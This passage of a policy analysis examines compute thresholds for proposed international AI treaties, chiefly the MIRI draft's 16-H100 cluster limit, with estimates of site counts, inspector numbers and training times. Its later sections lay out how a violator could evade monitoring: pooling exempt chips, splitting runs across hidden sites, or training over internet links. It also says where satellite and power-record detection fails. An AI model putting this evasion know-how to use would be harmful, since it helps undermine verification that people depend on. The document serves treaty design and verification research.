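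## A limit on clusters instead of single chips

A treaty can exempt home computers by regulating groups of chips instead of single chips. The MIRI draft regulates the "covered chip cluster", a set of linked chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing power or memory. The owner of one RTX 5090 would have nothing to declare. But the treaty body would have to find every site above the limit, and nobody knows how many there are.

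### What makes a set of chips a cluster

Article II of the draft sets two limits, and a set of AI chips that exceeds either one is covered. The first is a combined TPP of 253,184, which is 16 times the H100's. The second is 1,280 GB of accelerator memory, which is 16 times 80 GB. Chips count together if they meet any one of three conditions:

- They are in the same place.
- The connections between separate machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total.
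- Their owner has networked them to run a job together.

Scher and colleagues chose 25 gigabits per second because internet connections outside data centers are slower. The 25-gigabit figure is about 3 GB per second, compared with 900 GB per second for the link between H100s (author's calculation). The third condition covers chips that train a model together over a slower connection.

The memory limit matters most for chips with slow arithmetic and a lot of memory:

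| Chip | Most chips allowed by TPP | Most chips allowed by memory | Largest exempt set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Google TPU v6e | 17 | 40 | 17 |
| Nvidia H20 | 106 | 13 | 13 |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 31 | 13 | 13 |
| RTX 5090 | 37 | 40 | 37 |

*Author's calculations: 253,184 divided by each chip's TPP, and 1,280 GB divided by its memory.*

The H20 is below both US limits on single chips, but 14 of them in one room would be a covered cluster. The draft's example of 32 TPU v6e chips would also be covered, although each chip is below the H100 threshold. A chipmaker therefore gains little by making a chip slightly slower, because the owner could add only a few more chips to a cluster before reaching the limit.

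With the newest chips, the cluster rule covers even a single server. A standard server with eight B300s has 27 H100-equivalents by TPP, or 18 by 16-bit speed (author's calculations), which puts it above the threshold by either measure.

The first condition could cover far more than its drafters want. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. Between 48 and 160 ordinary PCs would therefore equal 16 H100s (author's calculation), and many office buildings have more than that. A shop with 38 boxed RTX 5090s in its storeroom would also exceed the limit. The draft leaves the precise definition of an AI chip to an annex, which would have to exclude such cases while still covering a room full of gaming cards bought for training.

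### Duties that belong to a site

A limit on single chips covers an H100 wherever it is. The cluster rule covers an H100 in a laboratory only if the laboratory has at least 16 others. Most engineering firms with one to eight workstation cards would be exempt, but the Shenzhen company that ordered 20,000 RTX PRO 5500s would not.

A limit on clusters would not make the register much shorter. States would still have to list the type, number and serial numbers of the chips in each covered cluster, and nearly all of the roughly 33 million accelerators sold by September 2026 are probably in a covered cluster. However, site operators would have the duties, and inspectors would plan their work around buildings.

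Article V bars states from spreading their chips over so many places that monitoring becomes infeasible, and it lets the treaty body order them to consolidate further into fewer buildings. The draft suggests that inspectors be able to reach every cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. Large data centers could stay where they are, under private ownership. Owners of clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

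Article VII then requires continuous checks on how each site uses its chips. Inspectors could use cameras, measure power and network traffic, or rerun a declared job to see whether the result matches. If they cannot verify a site, its operator must switch the chips off. The treaty body could also limit the bandwidth between chips, because training, with 2025 methods, needs much more of it than running a finished model. Military and intelligence sites could have less intrusive checks, though Scher and colleagues concede that other parties might see this as unfair.

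They cite the precedent of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. At that rate, 1,000 sites would need 2,000 inspectors, about seven times as many as the IAEA had in 2021 (author's calculation).

### How many sites exceed each size

Pilz and Heim counted data centers above 10 megawatts and above 0.1 megawatts, which roughly correspond to sites that could hold 10,000 and 100 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten could only narrow the number of sites that could hold 1,000 H100s to between 1,325 and 30,000. There is no published count of sites that could hold 16.

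Since most data centers have no AI cluster, an estimate for AI sites alone has to start from the world's total AI computing power, about 43 million H100-equivalents in September 2026. Suppose that the largest site has a million H100-equivalents, that every chip is in a site above the limit of 16, and that the number of sites grows by a constant factor each time the minimum size falls tenfold. Pilz and Heim's figures suggest a factor of about 5 for data centers in general. The table also shows factors of 3.2 and 10:

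| Site size (H100-equivalents) | Data centers of all kinds, 2023 | AI sites, factor 3.2 | AI sites, factor 5 | AI sites, factor 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10,000 | 335–1,325 | 390 | 460 | 390 |
| Above 1,000 | 1,325–30,000 | 1,300 | 2,400 | 3,900 |
| Above 100 | 10,000–30,000 | 4,300 | 12,000 | 39,000 |
| Above 16 | No count | 11,000 | 44,000 | 243,000 |

*The last three columns are the author's calculations from a power-law distribution of site sizes, fitted to the total computing power.*

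Changing the factor barely affects the estimate for the largest sites, but it changes the estimate at the draft's limit more than twentyfold. A factor of 10 is probably too high, since it gives more AI sites above 100 H100-equivalents than there were data centers of that size in 2023. The data are still good enough to plan inspections of sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents, but they give only a rough idea at 1,000 and are little help at 16.

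With a factor of 5, consolidating the smallest sites would cut the number to inspect from about 44,000 to about 2,800. About 41,000 of the current sites have fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents each, and together they hold about 4 million, or 9% of the world total. Those chips would fit in 400 sites holding 10,000 H100-equivalents each. Two resident inspectors at each remaining site would still require 5,600 people. The new sites would also need about 5 gigawatts of power if the chips used as much as H100s do (author's calculations), and few countries could supply that quickly.

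### How long a cluster at the limit would take

Sixteen H100s working with 16-bit numbers at 40% utilization would need about five years to reach the ban on training at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP:

10<sup>24</sup> ÷ (16 × 9.89 × 10<sup>14</sup> × 0.4) ≈ 158 million seconds, or 5.0 years

Scher and colleagues get two years because they assume 8-bit numbers and 50% utilization. Their draft counts each 8-bit operation as a full operation, so using the faster format does not reduce the total.

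| Chips and assumptions | 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP (approval needed) | 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP (ban on further training of existing models) | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP (ban on all training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s, 16-bit, 40% | 18 days | 6 months | 5.0 years |
| 16 H100s, 8-bit, 50% | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2.0 years |
| 64 H100s, 8-bit, 50% | 1.8 days | 18 days | 6 months |
| 100 H100s, 8-bit, 50% | 1.2 days | 12 days | 117 days |

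*Author's calculations, except for the times to reach 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP with 16 or 100 H100s at 8 bits and 50% utilization, which are from the MIRI draft.*

The middle column shows a weakness in the limit. The draft bans more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP of further training on models that existed before the agreement, since anyone can download many of them and make them more capable. An exempt cluster could break that ban in 73 days. The memory limit offers some protection. At 16 bytes per parameter, 1,280 GB is enough to train a model of about 80 billion parameters in full (author's calculation), so DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion, would not fit. But methods that change only a small part of a model need much less memory.

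### The dispute over 16

One objection is that 16 is far too low. The largest training runs of 2025 used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and 16 H100s at 50% utilization would need almost 2,000 years for that:

5 × 10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (16 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.5) = 62.5 billion seconds, or about 1,980 years

Those runs caused no catastrophe, so on this view a treaty could safely allow more. If algorithms became ten times as efficient, the cluster of 16 H100s would still need 198 years to complete such a run. If the goal were for the run to take at least 50 years, a treaty could allow four times as many chips, or about 64 H100s.

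The two sides start from different limits on training. The draft bans runs at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, one five-hundredth of the run in the objection, and 64 H100s could reach that in six months. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, so the drafters set the ban below the amount used to train the leading models of the day, which they did not consider dangerous in that sense. They also expected the agreement to be one or two years away, and better algorithms would make a 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP run more powerful by then.

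How much a higher limit would reduce the safety margin depends largely on the pace of algorithmic progress. If the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would match the ability of the largest 2025 runs after 5.7 years. The tenfold gain allowed for in the objection would take 2.1 years. Raising the limit from 16 to 64 would use up 1.3 years of the safety margin (author's calculations). That loss is small if the draft's ban on algorithm research works, but serious if the ban fails. MIRI thinks recent progress has been much faster than threefold a year.

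A limit of 64 would also reduce the number of covered sites from about 44,000 to 16,000 (author's calculation, with a factor of 5). MIRI gave this little weight. It accepts that a cluster of 16 H100s "probably isn't reliably monitorable", but hopes that someone would notice a training run that lasted 730 days. A reader commenting on the version MIRI posted to the forum LessWrong would instead start from what governments can enforce. If 27 hours on one H100 were enough to build a superintelligence, the reader argues, no limit on computing power would be practical, and a plan should not depend on one.

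The drafters had two other reasons for a low limit. A higher limit would make it easier for an owner to divide a forbidden run among several exempt clusters. Also, 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so a limit that low would affect very few individuals. The second reason will weaken if performance per dollar keeps rising by 49% a year, because the same computing power will then cost about $68,000 in 2030 (author's calculation). The draft mentions that the treaty body might need to lower the limit to 8, and in an emergency its director could do so immediately for up to thirty days.

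### Speed limits in other proposals

Two other proposals express their limits in FLOP per second. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would require a license above 10<sup>17</sup> and ban anything above 10<sup>19</sup>, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. The *Appendixes* to Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* would require any cluster with fast connections that can reach 10<sup>18</sup> to get regular permission from a remote authority to keep computing. They would also set a separate cap of 10<sup>20</sup> for running a model.

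| Proposal | Cluster limit (FLOP per second) | H100s at 16-bit speed | H100s at 8-bit speed | Ban on training (FLOP) | Time for a cluster at the limit to reach the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 16 | 8 | 10<sup>24</sup> | 4 years |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10<sup>17</sup> | 100 | 50 | 10<sup>27</sup> | 630 years |
| Aguirre | 10<sup>18</sup> | 1,000 | 500 | 10<sup>27</sup> | 63 years |

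*The H100 counts and times are the author's calculations, at 50% utilization of the stated speed. The MIRI draft also defines its limit by TPP, which gives 16 H100s at either bit length.*

The MIRI draft has the lowest cluster limit but leaves the smallest margin between that limit and its ban on training runs. A cluster just under the limit in *A Narrow Path* would have to run for centuries to break that proposal's ban. The higher limits are also easier to enforce because they cover fewer sites. With a factor of 5, Miotti's would cover about 12,000 sites and Aguirre's about 2,400, compared with 44,000 for the MIRI draft. But these proposals allow training runs a thousand times as large as the MIRI draft does, so they would be safe only if runs of that size are safe.

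### Small clusters and loose chips

Small sites lack most of the evidence that helps inspectors find large ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a computer program that identified every data center above 10 megawatts in a set of satellite images but missed all four of the smaller ones. A site with 10,000 H100s has cooling equipment that is unusually large for a building of its size. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s looks like a hospital's or hotel's, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-meter shipping container with ordinary air conditioning. Sixteen H100s in two servers draw about 20 kilowatts in total (author's calculation) and fit in a closet.

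The draft's appendix therefore relies on different evidence for clusters of different sizes. Authorities would find clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, partly by satellite. They would find those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Finding clusters between 16 and 100 would take up to two years and rely mainly on compulsory reports, payments to owners who hand over chips, sting operations and monitoring of the black market. This schedule conflicts with Article V, which gives states 120 days to locate and declare every covered cluster.

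Even a complete list of clusters would not show that everyone else is below the limit. An inspector who finds 16 H100s in an office can't tell whether the owner has another 16 across town. The draft forbids states to split up clusters or rotate chips among sites to avoid monitoring, but inspectors could prove a violation only if they knew which chips had been where. Nine owners with 15 H100s each could bring them together, train for 90 days to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and then take them back, and each owner would be within the rules before and after the run.

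To check for this, the treaty body needs records of single chips, which a cluster limit was supposed to make unnecessary. The draft only asks states to make reasonable efforts to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent. Scher and colleagues considered registering every such chip but decided against it, partly because they expect few chips to remain outside clusters once the clusters are registered. But they also estimate that smugglers have brought 100,000 to 1 million H100s into China. Even 100,000 would be enough for 6,250 exempt sets of 16 (author's calculation).

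Plan A, a 2026 proposal from the AI Futures Project for an agreement between the United States and China, starts with chip purchases instead. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, chip factories, buyers and data centers would register and accept inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell chips. This would provide the ownership records that the cluster rule lacks. Plan A leaves out consumer hardware for now because training one leading model would take an estimated 5–10% of the world's phones and computers.

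Chips could also enforce a cluster limit themselves. Keep the Future Human describes a list, built into each chip's hardware, of the other chips it may connect to. This would cap cluster size without an inspector having to count the chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues consider connection limits useful in the short term but easy to get around by running separate clusters or spreading the work over time. They would combine these limits with tracking of total computing use.

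Today's chips are not secure enough for such controls. Scher and colleagues expect that robust versions would take two to five years to develop, and that adding them to existing chips would take another one or two years if authorities already know where the chips are.

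## The computing power each threshold leaves unmonitored

Unmonitored capacity consists of chips below a treaty's threshold and undeclared chips above it. By September 2026, the accelerators below the H100 line had the combined computing power of about 6.1 million H100s, and those below the export-control line about 0.9 million. Nobody can count hidden chips this way, but a single concealed site could hold more computing power than one percent of either group.

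### The thresholds side by side

| Threshold | Chips covered (millions) | Approximate sites | Accelerators left out (million H100-equivalents) | Gaming cards left out (million H100-equivalents) | Extra chips per extra H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 line | 15–17 | 360–1,800 | 6.1 (4.7–7.5) | 9.4 | 0.4 |
| Export-control line, accelerators only | 23–25 | 420–2,100 | 0.9 (0.6–1.2) | 9.4 | 1.5 |
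| Every accelerator | 28–30 | 440–2,200 | None known | 9.4 | 5.6 |
| Export-control line plus a 48 GB memory line | 25–27 | 44,000–350,000 | 0.7 | 9.4 | 3.2 for workstation cards, 6.7 for H20s |
| 4,800 TPP for every chip | 26–28 | 3.3 million | 0.9 | 8.2 | 2.7 |
| 2,400 TPP for every chip | 51–53 | 24 million | 0.2 | 4.3 | 5.3 |
| 1,600 TPP for every chip | 86–88 | 58 million | Almost none | None counted | 7.9 |
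| Cluster limit of 16 H100-equivalents | Nearly all accelerators | 11,000–243,000 | Sets of 16 or fewer | Nearly all | Not comparable |

*Author's calculations for September 2026. The ranges for accelerators add up the low and high ends of Epoch AI's intervals, with 10% either way for Trainium2. The last column compares the second row with the first, the next three rows with the second, and each lower TPP line with the one above it. The count for every accelerator is at the low end of the 29–37 million projected earlier from total computing power.*

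If the threshold were lowered from the H100 line to the export-control line, a treaty body would have to record about 1.5 chips for each additional H100-equivalent it covered. If it were lowered further to include every accelerator, the body would have to record 5.6 chips for each additional H100-equivalent, because most of the remaining chips are slow TPU v5es and H20s.

The gaming figures assume an average TPP of 5,800 for cards above 4,800, 3,000 for the next group and 2,000 for the slowest. Because the number of cards is uncertain, the gaming total could be from 7 to 13 million H100-equivalents. It excludes laptops and cards with a TPP below 1,600. Even so, the gaming cards in the table have more computing power on paper than all the accelerators below the H100 line. The gaming total would fall by nearly half for training that adds up its results in 32-bit format.

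The number of chips per H100-equivalent is a poor guide to the inspection work involved. A visit to a data center full of the slowest accelerators would bring between 7,700 and 38,000 H100-equivalents under inspection, compared with about 0.4 for a visit to a home with one top gaming card (author's calculation). This is despite the fact that it takes 5.6 of those accelerators to equal one H100, and only 2.7 of the gaming cards.

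### How soon one percent could finish a forbidden run

Suppose that someone gathered one percent of the accelerator power that a threshold leaves out. Under the H100 line, that would be about 61,000 H100-equivalents. Working with 16-bit numbers at 40% utilization, they would reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 48 days:

10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (60,800 × 9.89 × 10<sup>14</sup> × 0.4) ≈ 4.16 million seconds

Under the export-control line, one percent would be about 9,200 H100-equivalents, and the same run would take about 320 days. The uncertainty in the chip counts alone widens these figures to 39–62 days and 250–520 days. Other assumptions matter more:

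| Size of run and assumptions | Chips below the H100 line | Chips below the export-control line |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, 1% of exempt power, 16-bit, 40% | 48 days | 320 days |
| Same, at 20% utilization | 96 days | 640 days |
| Same, with 8-bit numbers at 50% | 19 days | 130 days |
| Same as the first row, with 10% of exempt power | 5 days | 32 days |
| Same as the first row, with 0.1% of exempt power | 1.3 years | 8.7 years |
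| 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, otherwise as in the first row | 240 days | 4.4 years |
| 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, otherwise as in the first row | 12 hours | 3 days |

*Author's calculations.*

The run of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP is the size of Grok 4's, which Epoch AI lists as the largest known training run. Someone with one percent of the chips below the export-control line would need more than four years to match it. By then, the resulting model would be far behind the leading ones if their training runs keep growing fivefold a year, as they have since 2020.

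The last row shows that neither line protects a limit as low as the MIRI draft's 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, because a run of that size would take half a day under the higher line and three days under the lower one. The lower line would help substantially if a treaty banned runs above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, because a run of that size would last most of a year, giving whistleblowers and intelligence agencies more time to notice it.

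### Chips on paper and chips in one place

These times assume that the exempt chips are already connected and running, which is much more realistic for some than for others. Amazon's New Carlisle site, which the H100 threshold would miss because the site uses Trainium2 chips, had as much computing power as about 470,000 H100s in December 2025, according to Epoch AI. At 40% utilization, it could have finished a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP run in about six days (author's calculation).

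A smaller example is Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, China, which has 7% of the computing power of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to a November 2026 finding on Epoch AI's *AI chips* page. If Colossus 2 has the 1.1 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expected it to reach in July, Horinger has about 77,000 and would need 38 days (author's calculation). Horinger's Ascend chips are also below the H100 threshold.

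Below the export-control line, a violator would need many more chips and much more electricity. Finishing a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP run in 90 days takes about 32,500 H100-equivalents at 40% utilization:

| Chip | Lowest line that covers it | Chips needed | Share of those sold by late 2025 | Power needed (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v6e | Export-control line | 35,000 | 1.5% | 27 |
| Trainium2 | Export-control line | 48,000 | 3% | 48 |
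| A100 | Export-control line | 103,000 | 11% | 82 |
| TPU v5e | 2,400 TPP | 163,000 | 7% | 73 |
| H20 | 1,600 TPP | 217,000 | 15% | 174 |

*Author's calculations from Epoch AI's speeds, counts and power ratings. The share for Trainium2 uses the corrected count of 1.4 million, and the power ratings are doubled to allow for cooling and other equipment. The second column shows the highest of the TPP lines under discussion that would cover the chip.*

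Google could spare 163,000 of its v5e chips, but few other organizations could collect that many. A buyer using H20s would need about one in seven of all H20s ever sold, and a site with the power supply of a small city. With RTX 5090s, the run would take about 154,000 cards, or 13% of those estimated to be in use, and the cards alone would cost $600 million (author's calculation, using the card's slower speed with 32-bit accumulation).

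Memory would be only a minor obstacle. At 16 bytes per parameter, training a model as large as DeepSeek-V3 takes 10.7 terabytes of memory, which 336 TPU v6es could hold (author's calculation). The run would need a hundred times as many chips to compute fast enough.

A building that draws 27 megawatts or more is hard to hide from satellites, but the owner of exempt chips has no reason to hide it, because the chips are legal and only the training run is forbidden. Other governments could see the building but not what the chips were doing, so a treaty with a threshold also needs a rule that lets inspectors enter large sites full of exempt chips.

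### Training over ordinary internet links

A violator who cannot gather the chips in one building could connect them over the internet. For a long time this was too slow to be practical. Training splits the data among copies of a model, which must exchange the changes they have learned, called gradients, after each step. For a model with 8.6 billion parameters, each exchange moves about 34 GB, which takes 15 minutes at 300 megabits per second (author's calculation). In a data center, a whole training step takes less than a second.

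Newer methods send far less data. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi et al., 2026) describes the training of a 72-billion-parameter model by participants scattered across the internet. Each participant trains alone for 30 steps, then divides its changes to the model into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest from each block, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. It saves the rest for later rounds. This reduces each upload from 288 GB to about 2 GB, which takes less than a minute at 300 megabits per second (author's calculation: 72 billion × 64 × 14 ÷ 4,096 bits).

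Each participant in that run had to supply at least eight Nvidia B200s, which together have the 16-bit speed of about 18 H100s, so the MIRI draft's cluster limit would have covered every participant. The best evidence on consumer cards comes from Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*. They trained Pluralis-8B, an 8.6-billion-parameter model, over 40 days on 330 machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards.

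A home graphics card cannot hold and train a model of that size, so Avraham and colleagues divided it into seven stages. Each card held one stage, processed its part of the data and passed the result on. The system compressed the data between stages about a hundredfold, and cards holding the same stage compared a small fraction of their parameters without pausing their work. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times without stopping the run.

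| Run | Parameters (billions) | Training data (trillion tokens) | Total FLOP | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 | 1.0 | 6.0 × 10<sup>22</sup> | Approved; up to 112 H100s |
| Psyche Consilience | 40 | 1.2 | 2.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> | Approved |
| Covenant-72B | 72 | 1.1 | 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> | Open; at least eight B200s each |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 | 0.5 | 2.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> | Open; mostly consumer cards |

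*Sizes from Lidin and colleagues and Avraham and colleagues. Total FLOP is the author's calculation, at six operations per parameter per token.*

All four runs exceed the 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP at which the MIRI draft requires approval. Covenant-72B used almost half of the 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP at which the draft bans training, but only a thousandth of the computation used for Grok 4. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), which introduced Covenant-72B's training method, describes the run as about seven times the scale of the previous record.

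Covenant-72B also works well for its size. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, compared with 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a data center on nearly twice as much data. But a large run over the internet can still produce a weak model. Psyche Consilience used more than half as much computation as Covenant-72B and scored 24.2%, no better than guessing among four answers.

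Consumer cards lost less efficiency than might be expected. Pluralis-8B processed 4.2 tokens for every trillion operations its machines could have performed, 63% of what H100s in a data center achieved. Its utilization was about 22%, compared with 34% for the H100s (author's calculation: 4.2 × 6 × 8.6 billion ÷ 1 trillion). The whole pool was only about as fast as 41 H100s. At the same utilization, a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in 90 days would take a pool of about 600 H100-equivalents, fifteen times as large as this one, and a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would take 60,000 (author's calculations).

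It is unclear whether the method would work at that larger scale. Bigger models need more stages or bigger cards, and each extra stage adds another slow link. In tests on a model with about a billion parameters, training suffered when fewer than about 85% of the machines took part in the averaging, though it recovered once the failed machines were removed. Covenant-72B had fewer participants than planned for part of its run, so Lidin and colleagues had to lengthen the training schedule.

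Both open runs also recruited strangers in public, which a treaty violator could not do. But a government that connected several of its own sites would avoid most of these difficulties, because its machines would be reliable and its links faster than a home connection. Slow links therefore offer little protection against a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. They make a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP very unlikely on scattered gaming cards, but not across a dozen medium-sized data centers.

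### Chips above the line that nobody declared

A treaty's threshold has no effect on chips that their owners conceal. Koopmanschap and Barten concluded that outsiders could find most sites with 10,000 or more H100-equivalents if the owners did not try to hide them. Detection gets much harder below that size. An actively hidden site could escape notice even with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though Koopmanschap and Barten consider 100,000 difficult to conceal.

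| Computing power of hidden site | Time to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Time to reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100-equivalents | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 3 days | 293 days |
| 100,000 H100-equivalents | 7 hours | 29 days |

*Author's calculations, with 16-bit numbers at 40% utilization.*

A hidden site of 10,000 H100-equivalents would have slightly more computing power than one percent of all the accelerators below the export-control line. A site of 100,000 would have more computing power than one percent of those below the H100 line.

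The evidence for the boundary at 10,000 H100-equivalents is thin. It comes mainly from Joshua Clymer's 2025 satellite-image program, which missed all four sites below 10 megawatts, but those sites drew only 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. The test included no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the true boundary could be as low as about 3,200 H100-equivalents. Even a program that could find 53% of small sites would miss four in a row 5% of the time (author's calculation: 0.47<sup>4</sup> ≈ 0.05). Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

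The physical reasoning behind the boundary is more convincing than the test. Cooling towers are economical only above 5 to 10 megawatts. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have one, compared with only 3% of smaller ones. A site with 10,000 H100s fits in about 2,000 square meters, so a row of cooling towers beside it would look unusual for a building that size.

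Other methods of detection have their own gaps:

- Electricity records show a steady 10-megawatt load, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. The United States alone has 137 known mining sites with a combined capacity of over 10,000 megawatts. An owner can also generate power on site.
- Aircraft can take sharper pictures than satellites, but the state below can refuse to let them in.
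- Seismic sensors can pick up vibrations from underground cooling equipment, but only if someone already suspects the location.
- Communications intercepts reveal little, because most of the traffic in a training run stays inside the building.

Sales records set a rough upper limit on how many chips could be hidden. Of the 4.5 million accelerators that Epoch AI could not trace to a named company, Koopmanschap and Barten attribute 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to other owners. They expect that further work could trace all but about a million. This limit depends on the estimated total of 20.2 million accelerators, because chips missing from the total would not appear among the untraced ones. The margin of error on that total is larger than a million.

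A violator could also split a training run across several hidden sites. Scher and Thiergart expect a treaty to push violators toward this, since without a treaty, large runs would take place in a few big data centers. At the 22% utilization of Pluralis-8B, twelve sites with 5,000 H100s each could complete a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP run in 90 days (author's calculation). Each site would draw about 6.4 megawatts, which is in the range that the satellite program never tested.

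### Lowering the line or searching for hidden chips

An inspectorate with limited staff has to choose between covering more chips and looking for chips that should already be on the register. The staff needed for one visit a year to each site gives a rough price for the first option:

| Step | H100-equivalents brought in | Extra inspectors | H100-equivalents per inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the H100 line to the export-control line | 5.2 million | 6–29 | 180,000–900,000 |
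| From there to every accelerator | 0.9 million | 2–11 | 80,000–400,000 |
| Workstation cards with 48 GB or more | 0.11 million | 875–7,000 | 16–130 |
| Gaming cards above 4,800 | 1.2 million | 8,300 | 150 |
| Gaming cards from 2,400 to 4,799 | 3.9 million | 52,000 | 76 |
| Gaming cards from 1,600 to 2,399 | 4.3 million | 85,000 | 51 |

*Author's calculations: 4.7 days per data center, one day per workstation site, eight homes a day and 50 field days per inspector.*

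Nobody has published a comparable figure for searches. If each investigator found one hidden site of 10,000 H100-equivalents a year, which is probably optimistic, moving to the export-control line would still bring in 18 to 90 times as much computing power per person. But an investigator who found one such site in 60 years would bring in more computing power than an inspector who visited homes to check gaming cards above 4,800.

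However, hidden chips are probably more dangerous than exempt chips with the same computing power. Someone who hides 10,000 H100s has already broken the treaty and probably plans to use them for something it forbids, while most exempt chips serve ordinary customers. If hidden chips are more than 90 times as likely as exempt ones to be used in a forbidden run, searching for them would be the better use of staff even at the export-control threshold. Whether they are depends on how many governments want to cheat, which can't be determined from chip counts.

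The case for a lower threshold is strongest when a few known companies own the exempt chips, as Google and Amazon do between the two accelerator thresholds. Inspectors would know whom to ask, and the companies could hardly deny having the chips. A lower threshold also has a lasting effect. Factories can make new exempt chips every year, but if a treaty body tracks all new covered chips, the hidden stock of covered chips can only shrink as old ones fail. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that, with such tracking, searches are needed only when the treaty begins. Scher and Thiergart also expect tracking chips to be more reliable than looking for secret data centers.

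The case for searching for undeclared chips is stronger than the case for lowering the threshold during those first years, and again once the remaining exempt chips are slow and scattered. Accelerators below the export-control threshold hold only about 2% of the world's AI computing power. Lowering the threshold would also create more undeclared chips. If one in ten owners of top gaming cards failed to register, the records would be missing 330,000 cards with the combined power of about 120,000 H100s, and investigators would have to separate careless owners from deliberate violators.

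The treaty's limit on training matters as much as the number of staff. If the limit is 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, a violator needs tens of thousands of H100-equivalents to finish within a few months, so a lower monitoring threshold and a search for large sites can both hinder it. If the limit is 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, 130 H100s are enough, and satellites cannot find a group that small at any monitoring threshold. The treaty body would have to rely on factory records, informants and a complete account of the chips sold before the treaty began.
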